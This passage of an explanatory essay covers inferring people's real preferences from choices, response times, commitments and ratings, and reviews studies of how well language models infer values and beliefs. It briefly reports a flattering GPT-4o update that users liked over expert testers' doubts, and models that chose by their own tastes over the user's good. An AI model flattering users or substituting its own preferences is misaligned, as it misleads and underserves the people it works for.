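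They tested this only on simulated users. Recommending by the inferred value gave users the highest benefit possible in the simulation, while recommending by engagement gave them about half as much when temptation and value were even slightly opposed. When the effects of temptation and value faded at the same rate, the program could not separate them. One of the tests used about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data, so a real platform would have to pool data from similar people.

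The model leaves out long-term addiction, which is where the idea is most likely to fail. Bob has returned to his cigarettes every day for years. People can also stop returning to something because it worked, as when a job site finds them a job. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term use tend to go together, so return visits may still be a better guide than clicks on average. But a platform that tried to maximise return visits could do so by continually tempting people back.

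### How long people take to choose

The time a choice takes can show how strong a preference is, which choice frequencies alone may not. If the woman eats the crisps on 73 evenings out of 100, eating could still be the worse option on average. If eating is better than not eating by 1 on those 73 evenings and worse by 5 on the other 27, the average difference is −0.62. Softmax choice rules this out by assuming a particular pattern of noise, but choice frequencies cannot confirm that assumption.

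Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can take its place. They rely on a well-established finding that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If leaving the crisps really were better by 5 on those 27 evenings, she would decide to leave them quickly. If she hesitates instead, the advantage was probably small. Writing p for the share of evenings on which she eats them, they prove that eating is at least as good on average if, for every time t,

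F(leave, t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(eat, t)

where F(leave, t) is the share of her decisions to leave the crisps that take no longer than t, and F(eat, t) is the same for her decisions to eat them. In plain terms, wherever the observer stops the clock, she must already have decided to eat on at least as many evenings as she has decided not to. If within two seconds she has decided to eat on 40 evenings and not to on 5, the condition holds at that point. If the numbers are 10 and 20, it fails, and her choices no longer show which option is better.

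If the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to rank two snacks that she has never chosen between. Suppose she usually picks nuts over both crisps and apples, but takes longer when the alternative is crisps. Crisps must then be closer to nuts in value, so she prefers crisps to apples. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which point in each set of response times to compare, since comparing the averages can give the wrong answer.

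Machine-learning researchers have applied the same idea to people who rate chatbots. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) study anonymous raters with different preferences. They use the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, 80% of raters prefer reply A by 0.5 and 20% prefer reply B by 3. The average preference favours B by 0.2, but raters pick A 59% of the time, so standard training would favour A. Response times show that the raters who prefer B have the stronger preference, because they take 0.33 units of time on average, compared with 0.92 for those who prefer A. The researchers prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each rater answers only once.

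They assume that all raters have the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious. A hasty rater who prefers A by 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.5 would take 0.24 units of time to decide, and so would seem to feel more strongly than the people who prefer B by 3. Using the average as the target is a further normative choice, since someone could argue that a mild preference held by 80% of people should count for more.

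Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum today (up to $9.50) and $10 after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 of these choices, their estimate of how people traded money against delay had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. This was a small improvement on a method that used choices alone, which scored about 0.994. The target was an average of estimates made from each person's own choices, so it included any present bias in those choices.

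Response times also depend on how fast people read and how long the text is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by the same rater. They sort each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward function to put a larger gap between the two options when the choice was faster. On artificial data with simulated response times, this method needed 61 to 83% as much data as standard training to reach the same accuracy. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot always adapt to new people from their choices alone, but can when response times are added.

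All these methods treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat fast, automatic behaviour as a reason for doubt. When the woman reaches back into the bag without a pause, she may love crisps or may not be deciding at all, and an observer can't tell which from her speed. Response times can help an observer account for random noise in choices, but they may make the inference worse when the problem is habit.

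Even with gambles, response times and self-reports can disagree. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention an experiment on preference reversals in which people took longer to choose a gamble when they later put a higher price on the one they had rejected, which suggests that those preferences were weak. But the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study had rated the preferences they reversed as no weaker than the ones they didn't.

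### Commitments made in advance

When the woman gives the bag to a neighbour at three in the afternoon, she predicts that she won't want the crisps and also gives up the chance to decide later. People can have good reasons to change a plan, because they learn things after making it, such as how tiring the day was. But someone who expects to learn something useful and trusts herself to act on it has a reason to keep her options open. Deliberately giving up an option is therefore better evidence of a self-control problem than a change of mind, and it involves a greater sacrifice than answering a survey.

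In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals, and 28% opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money suggested present bias were more likely than other women to open the account. Their answers and their choice of account are each imperfect evidence, but both support the explanation that they wanted to guard against their own present bias.

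A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that could penalise them for missing a target but never pay them extra for meeting it. Many signed up to go more often, and did. But about half of these people also accepted a contract to go less often, which makes little sense as a way to overcome laziness. Some may have misunderstood the offer or agreed to please the researchers. People who accepted contracts were also not much more likely to have a measurable self-control problem.

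A commitment is therefore more convincing if the person would have refused the opposite one. The absence of a commitment is even weaker evidence, because someone who does not foresee a temptation has no reason to guard against it. For example, smart pantry users who ask for a limit on crisps may need it less than users who never ask for one.

### Ratings and hypothetical choices

Economists can also ask people how much they like something or what they would choose. People often say they would buy things they later don't buy, but the exaggeration may be consistent enough to correct for. For example, if people buy existing snacks about two thirds as often as they say they would, and 60% say they would buy a new snack, a reasonable forecast is that 40% will buy it.

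Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2013) developed this idea in *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*. They measured how people's ratings of products related to how often people actually chose them, then used that relationship to predict how demand would respond to price. In a laboratory experiment, the predictions were accurate where the standard methods failed or could not be used. The method assumes that the relationship holds in new situations.

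The researchers fit the ratings to real choices, so the result is a forecast of behaviour. If people buy more crisps than is good for them, a perfect forecast will include the excess. An economist who wants to use ratings to correct choices must treat the ratings, or some part of them, as the standard of welfare.

That means taking the faults of self-report seriously. The best known is social desirability, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Researchers can estimate its size by making individual answers private. For example, each person flips a coin in secret, says "yes, I regret it" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of people regret it. If 50% say so when a doctor asks them openly, much of the reported regret is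 probably politeness. This method estimates the rate for the whole group, but it can't show whether this particular woman was sincere.

People also use rating scales differently. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and averages can hide this. Suppose everyone is "fairly satisfied" with one feed, while half are "dissatisfied" and half "very satisfied" with another. If we score "dissatisfied" as 1, "fairly satisfied" as 2 and "very satisfied" as 3, both feeds average 2. But the second feed is better if "very satisfied" people are much happier than a score of 3 suggests, and the first is better if "dissatisfied" people are much unhappier than a score of 1 suggests. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that changing such assumptions can easily reverse comparisons between groups.

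Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked more than 3,000 people calibration questions that should have had the same answer for everyone. People used the rating scales in substantially different ways, and correcting for this changed some of the conclusions drawn from their ratings. The audit of Facebook's feed avoided part of this problem by comparing each person's ratings only with their own other ratings, but such comparisons cannot show who would gain more from a change.

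### Setting the weights

An observer with several sources of evidence has to decide how much each should count. Suppose the woman eats the crisps on seven evenings out of ten, and on five afternoons she says that she would rather not. The observer considers the same two hypotheses as before, that eating the crisps is better by 1 or that leaving them is better by 1. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, the logarithm of the odds in favour of eating is 4 times the rationality parameter for evening choices, minus 5 times the parameter for afternoon statements.

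| Parameter for evening choices | Parameter for afternoon statements | Logarithm of the odds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Eating is better, by odds of 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Leaving is better, by odds of 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3 | Leaving is better, by odds of 20 to 1 |

Letting the data set the weights gives more weight to whichever source is larger and more consistent, and a compulsive habit can be very consistent. If the observer picks the parameters that fit best, without letting them go below 0, "leaving is better" fits 14 times as well as "eating is better", because her statements never vary while her evenings do, and the best fit treats the evenings as noise. If she had eaten the crisps on all ten evenings, "eating is better" would fit 32 times as well. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it trusted the many users who liked its flattering update to GPT-4o over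 the expert testers who had doubts.

The weights are therefore a normative assumption. An observer who gives priority to the afternoon statements assumes that calm judgement has more authority than what appeals to her at nine o'clock, which philosophers dispute. Giving the sources equal weight is also an assumption, since it treats a craving and a considered opinion as equally good evidence of the same thing. Some weights are easier to defend than others. Few people, for example, would object to discounting a rating given by accident.

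Kleinberg and Mullainathan distinguish this problem from balancing several goals. A navigation app can trade journey time against fuel use because it measures both. A platform that balances clicks against comments may still leave out its actual goal, since neither measures what users want.

### Testing a combined measure

Nobody can check a combined measure of value against the true answer. Educational and psychological testers have the same problem when they measure things like reading ability, and Milli and colleagues adopt five kinds of evidence that those testers use.

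If a platform records only clicks, no formula can turn them into a good measure of value, because users have had no way to express regret. Researchers should also find out why people behave as they do, for instance by asking them to talk through their choices. The parts of the measure should then fit together sensibly. The Twitter researchers tested this by checking that a reply counted for more than a click.

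The measure should also agree with evidence that researchers did not use to build it. If they combine clicks and survey answers, for example, they could test whether the result predicts who later pays for a time limit and would refuse to pay for the opposite. The measure should not vary with things that should be irrelevant, such as the race of a post's author.

Finally, researchers have to test the measure in use. A measure can be accurate on ordinary content and fail once a platform maximises it, because the posts with the highest scores tend to be those whose value it overestimates most. If true value and error follow bell curves of equal width, posts that score 4 points above the mean have a true value only 2 points above it on average. A convincing test would assign people at random to a feed ranked by the new measure or to their usual feed, then survey them again after the ranking has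 changed. It should last long enough for the novelty to wear off and report results for the most vulnerable users separately, since an average could hide harm to them.

Recent trials have tested parts of this approach. In the 2026 experiment that built feeds from interviews, more participants preferred the new feed than preferred the baseline. This is evidence that people's stated wishes contain useful information, but the experiment compared one kind of stated preference with another. The evidence would be stronger if the same people still chose the new feed several months later, including late at night, and were still glad of it the next day.

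## Whether language models already know enough about people

Anyone who combines choices with ratings, response times and commitments has to decide what each indicates about a person. Language models may already contain much of the knowledge this requires, because their training data includes novels, advice columns, court judgments and online quarrels, in which people explain, excuse and criticise what others do.

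Watching the woman cannot show whether she has a self-control problem or hates crisps and wants a bad night, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. An observer therefore has to start with some view of which is likelier. A model can get that view from human writing, which contains many descriptions of people who get rid of snacks because they know they will eat them, and hardly any of people who snack in order to lie awake. If the model learned from this to put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the self-control account, its odds would be the same after a year of watching her, much as a sensible friend's would.

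A language model can also use any detail somebody can put into words, not just the few factors a programmer listed in advance. For example, if it is the neighbour's son's birthday, the woman may have given the crisps away at three as a present rather than a precaution.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only inference from behaviour and simplicity. Writing is behaviour too, so a developer who relies on writing has to assume that people's written judgements of each other are mostly sincere and sensible. Most people would accept that normative assumption more readily than a hand-written theory of every human bias.

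The main objection is that a model learns the explanations people commonly give, and these may be wrong. Writers have often blamed laziness for behaviour caused by illness, and training a model on more writing of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Explanations also vary between cultures. And a model may contain the right knowledge about someone but fail to use it when acting for them.

### What models infer from a pattern of choices

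A patient always picks doctors who take the time to explain treatment options, even when this means a longer wait. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants a say in their treatment, or that they like family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test from cases like this in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

In their test, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants, each of which combines a deep value with a surface feature. The user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. After 5, 20 or 40 such examples, the researchers swap the surface features. They then ask a language model whether the user would pick the harm-avoiding assistant, which now writes informally, or the justice-promoting one, which now writes formally. The *deep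 value generalization rate* is the share of answers that follow the value. A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always follows the surface feature scores 0.

The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Crowdworkers helped select 20 pairs of surface features that seemed shallow and about equally attractive. The researchers set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and education, and collected 104,725 usable answers from nine models. The average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below chance.

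| Model | Ordinary question | Told to follow the deep value | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
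| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so no number of them can show which is right. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference: the rate was 0.31 with the fewest and 0.30 with the two larger sets. The test therefore measures what a model assumes when behaviour leaves the question open, and language models would have to supply that assumption. These models mostly assumed that the user cared about the formal writing.

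That assumption isn't always wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values do not always guide choices, and some users may care more about style. In one of the validation studies, people who knew a user's values predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but none of these studies gave people the swapped test, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30.

The explicit instruction specified which kind of pattern to follow, but the models' average still rose only to 0.33, so an unclear task is a weaker explanation for these low scores. Models did well on the validation tasks, which named the values involved, so they seem to have had difficulty working out which value lay behind the choices. Reasoning step by step made this worse, apparently because the models' written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

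The newest of the nine models date from April 2025, and none was designed to reason at length before answering, so these rates may not hold for current models. The test also used only examples in which the value and the surface feature appeared together. In a real record, one would sometimes appear without the other, and a model could learn from those cases.

### Assumptions that come with the model

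A developer who relies on a language model's assumptions also needs to know where they came from. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, investigated this by applying the logic of inverse reinforcement learning to the models themselves. They asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five. The eight possible replies ranged from blunt to flattering. The researchers then fitted a decision model that psychologists had developed for polite speech, in which a speaker chooses by the softmax rule and the value of a reply is

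U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

Information is how well the reply conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness is how good an opinion the listener infers from it. Appearance is how well the reply presents the speaker as striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness. People who try to be both honest and kind often call a bad cake "not amazing", which serves all three to some degree.

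The fitted balance runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind, to 1, for one who wants to seem purely informative. In the original human study it was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind. Language models given the same instructions shifted much further in each direction. Letting them reason briefly before answering raised their usual balance by about 0.2, towards seeming informative.

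Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, through training on human or synthetic feedback. They trained each model on two sets of feedback with two methods, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The feedback moved the weights in the expected direction. For example, a set that stressed harmlessness led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama whichever feedback it received, so the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback.

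These weights describe the models' answers. Developers fit separate reward models to people's ratings, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in those. The researchers trained reward models on top of different language models while controlling the source and amount of feedback. The reward models still differed in the values they rewarded, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to different words. Two developers who started from different language models could therefore collect identical ratings and infer different values from them. Each would have adopted normative assumptions by choosing a language model, probably without seeing them written down.

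A model's default assumptions can also be too uniform. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured justice over autonomy in about 70% of dilemmas in all five languages tested, so people who disagree about the two would all have faced the same default. Users can state their priorities, and the model could usually follow a ranking of values that went against its default, though noticeably less well in Hindi.

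### Knowing something and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would get half the answers right.

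| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

These results are now out of date, since the newest model in the table came out in 2025. They are still useful because the third question closely resembles the one an observer has to answer about the woman. A model that classifies Mary's action as unreasonable has treated her lack of information as bad judgement. It might equally infer that the woman was careless when she bought the packet with the false fat label, or that she didn't mind the fat.

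The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question, its score on the third rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's score only to 42.2%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, partly because they could reason at length without considering what the person knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away, even though the neighbour could not see the snake.

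*Value Leakage* (2026) found a different gap between judgement and action. In a task about choosing activities, models were also asked what they preferred and what they thought would be good for the user. Their own preferences typically predicted their choices better than their judgements of the user's good did, although preferences and judgements were closely related. Claude models at their highest reasoning setting showed no leakage of this kind in the task, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. So an assistant could describe a person's interests correctly and still choose something closer to its own taste.

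### Systems that infer goals and beliefs

One way to make a model use what it knows is to build the steps of the inference into a program. AutoToM, described by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, uses a language model to construct a small Bayesian model of a person and then works backwards from the person's actions. The language model proposes possible goals and beliefs and estimates how likely each action would be under them. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds another variable or looks further back in the story. It scores each candidate model by

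utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

where α sets the penalty for complexity.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model leaves out her goal and what she does next, so it gives an even chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. The program then adds both. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

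Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM, which used GPT-4o for every step, answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. It came within two percentage points of a version whose variables researchers had specified by hand. Structuring the inference therefore made the language model considerably more accurate than it was by itself.

But the stories have known answers, and the score rewards confidence, which is safe only if the program's assumptions are right. The program can add variables such as goals, beliefs and observations, but none for present bias or habit. The language model's estimates could still reflect such lapses, since the model may have learned that people on a diet often eat crisps at night. But the assumption would then be unstated and harder to check.

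AutoToM is slow because it calls a language model many times. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains small models to produce several guesses about a person's goal at once, with a probability for each. Training rewards guesses that are plausible in themselves and that, if true, would make the person's actions likely, with a bonus for spreading probability across several guesses. This training requires no record of what the person wanted.

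The plausibility score addresses a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose someone has put two plates on a table. The goal "lay the table for two" might make these actions 20% likely, while "move every object in the kitchen" makes them 40% likely, since almost anything the person does would serve that goal. If a language model rates the goals themselves as 10% and 0.1% plausible, the combined scores are 0.02 and 0.0004, so the sensible goal scores far higher. The researchers found that, without the plausibility score, a model could score highly for explaining actions by listing every possible item in the goal. However, removing it reduced the time saved in simulated households only from 19.1% to 17%, perhaps because the simulated people were pursuing simple goals competently.

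In a simple grid world, one of the trained models helped simulated people finish 24.5% faster, whereas GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash saved no time because their guesses kept changing. In a test with 12 real people doing household tasks in a simulator, the trained model cut the time taken by 19.7% and Gemini 3 Flash by 23.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Before its extra training, the trained model cut the time by only 2.6%.

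The researchers chose these people's tasks, so the study shows that the system can recognise an assigned goal and help with it. The study didn't test whether people wanted to finish sooner, and someone who cooks to relax may not want a helper to cut the time by a fifth.

### Checking the inferences with the people concerned

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the choices and another received only the instructions. When the same people chose again from similar lotteries, the copy with the choices predicted 74% of their new choices and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. Just two of a person's choices were as useful as their written instructions, presumably because the model already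 had a good deal of information about how people gamble.

About half of people got better predictions from their choices, a quarter from their instructions, and a quarter did equally well with either. When they had to pick one of the two agents, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

This experiment scores agents against what people chose later, so an agent gets credit for reproducing their mistakes. Many people take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four. This pattern violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many people changed lottery choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. An agent that predicted the original choices perfectly would have been wrong about what those people wanted on reflection.

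Conversations are another source of evidence, but users do not type everything they think. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected users' own reports of their thoughts during conversations with language models. These thoughts differed from the messages and were difficult for language models to infer, yet they helped predict what users did next. An assistant that works only from messages therefore misses relevant information, some of which it could recover by asking.

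*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far of whether language models can infer people's lasting motives. Participants let a program record their computer screens for at least four days. One language model described what each person was doing, and another looked for tensions and recurring patterns in each day's descriptions, then did the same across days. A single observation could support several conclusions. Juggling administrative tasks, for example, might suggest that someone takes on too much or that they are avoiding harder work.

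Nine people rated the resulting statements about themselves, along with statements from an earlier system that mostly reported facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. The new statements scored lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion.

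Zhao and colleagues then gave the inferred motives to an agent called Dawn, which proposed ways of helping 12 other people with their work. These people rated from 1 to 7 how well each proposal addressed their underlying needs. Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60, compared with 3.84 for an agent that knew only about the current task. The two scored the same for immediate usefulness.

This is encouraging because the people themselves were the judges. But people readily accept personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and the study did not test for this by having participants rate statements derived from a stranger's screen. Participants also judged proposals soon after seeing them, before they could know how following the advice would turn out.

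The program mistakenly treated a conflict between one participant's research and the time he spent cooking with friends as harmful. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem, though the program's statement made him wonder whether he cooked too much. The program had described his behaviour correctly but added a common opinion about work that he didn't share. Another participant found that several statements fitted her only as she was during the recording, which took place over her spring break.

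### A test against later endorsement

A decisive experiment would compare a model's inferences with what people endorse after they have had relevant information and time to reflect. Researchers could recruit several hundred people in different countries and, with their consent, record some of their everyday choices for a month or two, focusing on those they might not endorse on reflection, such as evening snacks, phone use and automatic savings. For each choice, the model would predict whether the person would eventually endorse their usual option or an alternative.

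The researchers would keep these predictions secret, because participants who saw them might come to agree with them, as the man who cooked with his friends nearly did. Participants would then receive the relevant facts and live with each option for several weeks, in random order. They would then choose which to keep, once in the afternoon and once at the time of day when they usually face the choice. The researchers would ask them again some months later.

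The model would have to predict what people will endorse better than three simpler methods: assuming they will endorse what they usually do, assuming they will endorse what they said they wanted at the start, and asking a close friend. The researchers should also have the model predict each person's endorsements from another participant's records. If those predictions were just as accurate, the model would be relying on what people in general endorse, not on anything it learned from the person's own behaviour.

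Overall accuracy would be a misleading score. Suppose that, out of 1,000 decisions, people end up endorsing their usual choice in 800. A program that always predicts the usual choice is right 80% of the time, yet it identifies none of the exceptions. A language model that correctly identifies 120 of the 200 exceptions, but also wrongly predicts a change in 80 of the other cases, is right 84% of the time. But an assistant that acted on the model's predictions would wrongly override 80 choices to correct 120, and many people would not accept that trade-off. The researchers should therefore report both kinds of error, separately for each country and language.

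If a model did well on the exceptions and seldom overrode choices that people stood by, it would contain enough information about people to help with decisions of this kind, even if nobody could write down its assumptions. This conclusion would still depend on accepting informed endorsement as the standard, and people can endorse an option that is bad for them because they have grown used to it. Some participants might also keep choosing one option every afternoon and the other every night, even after months of living with both, so the model would have no settled endorsement to predict for them.
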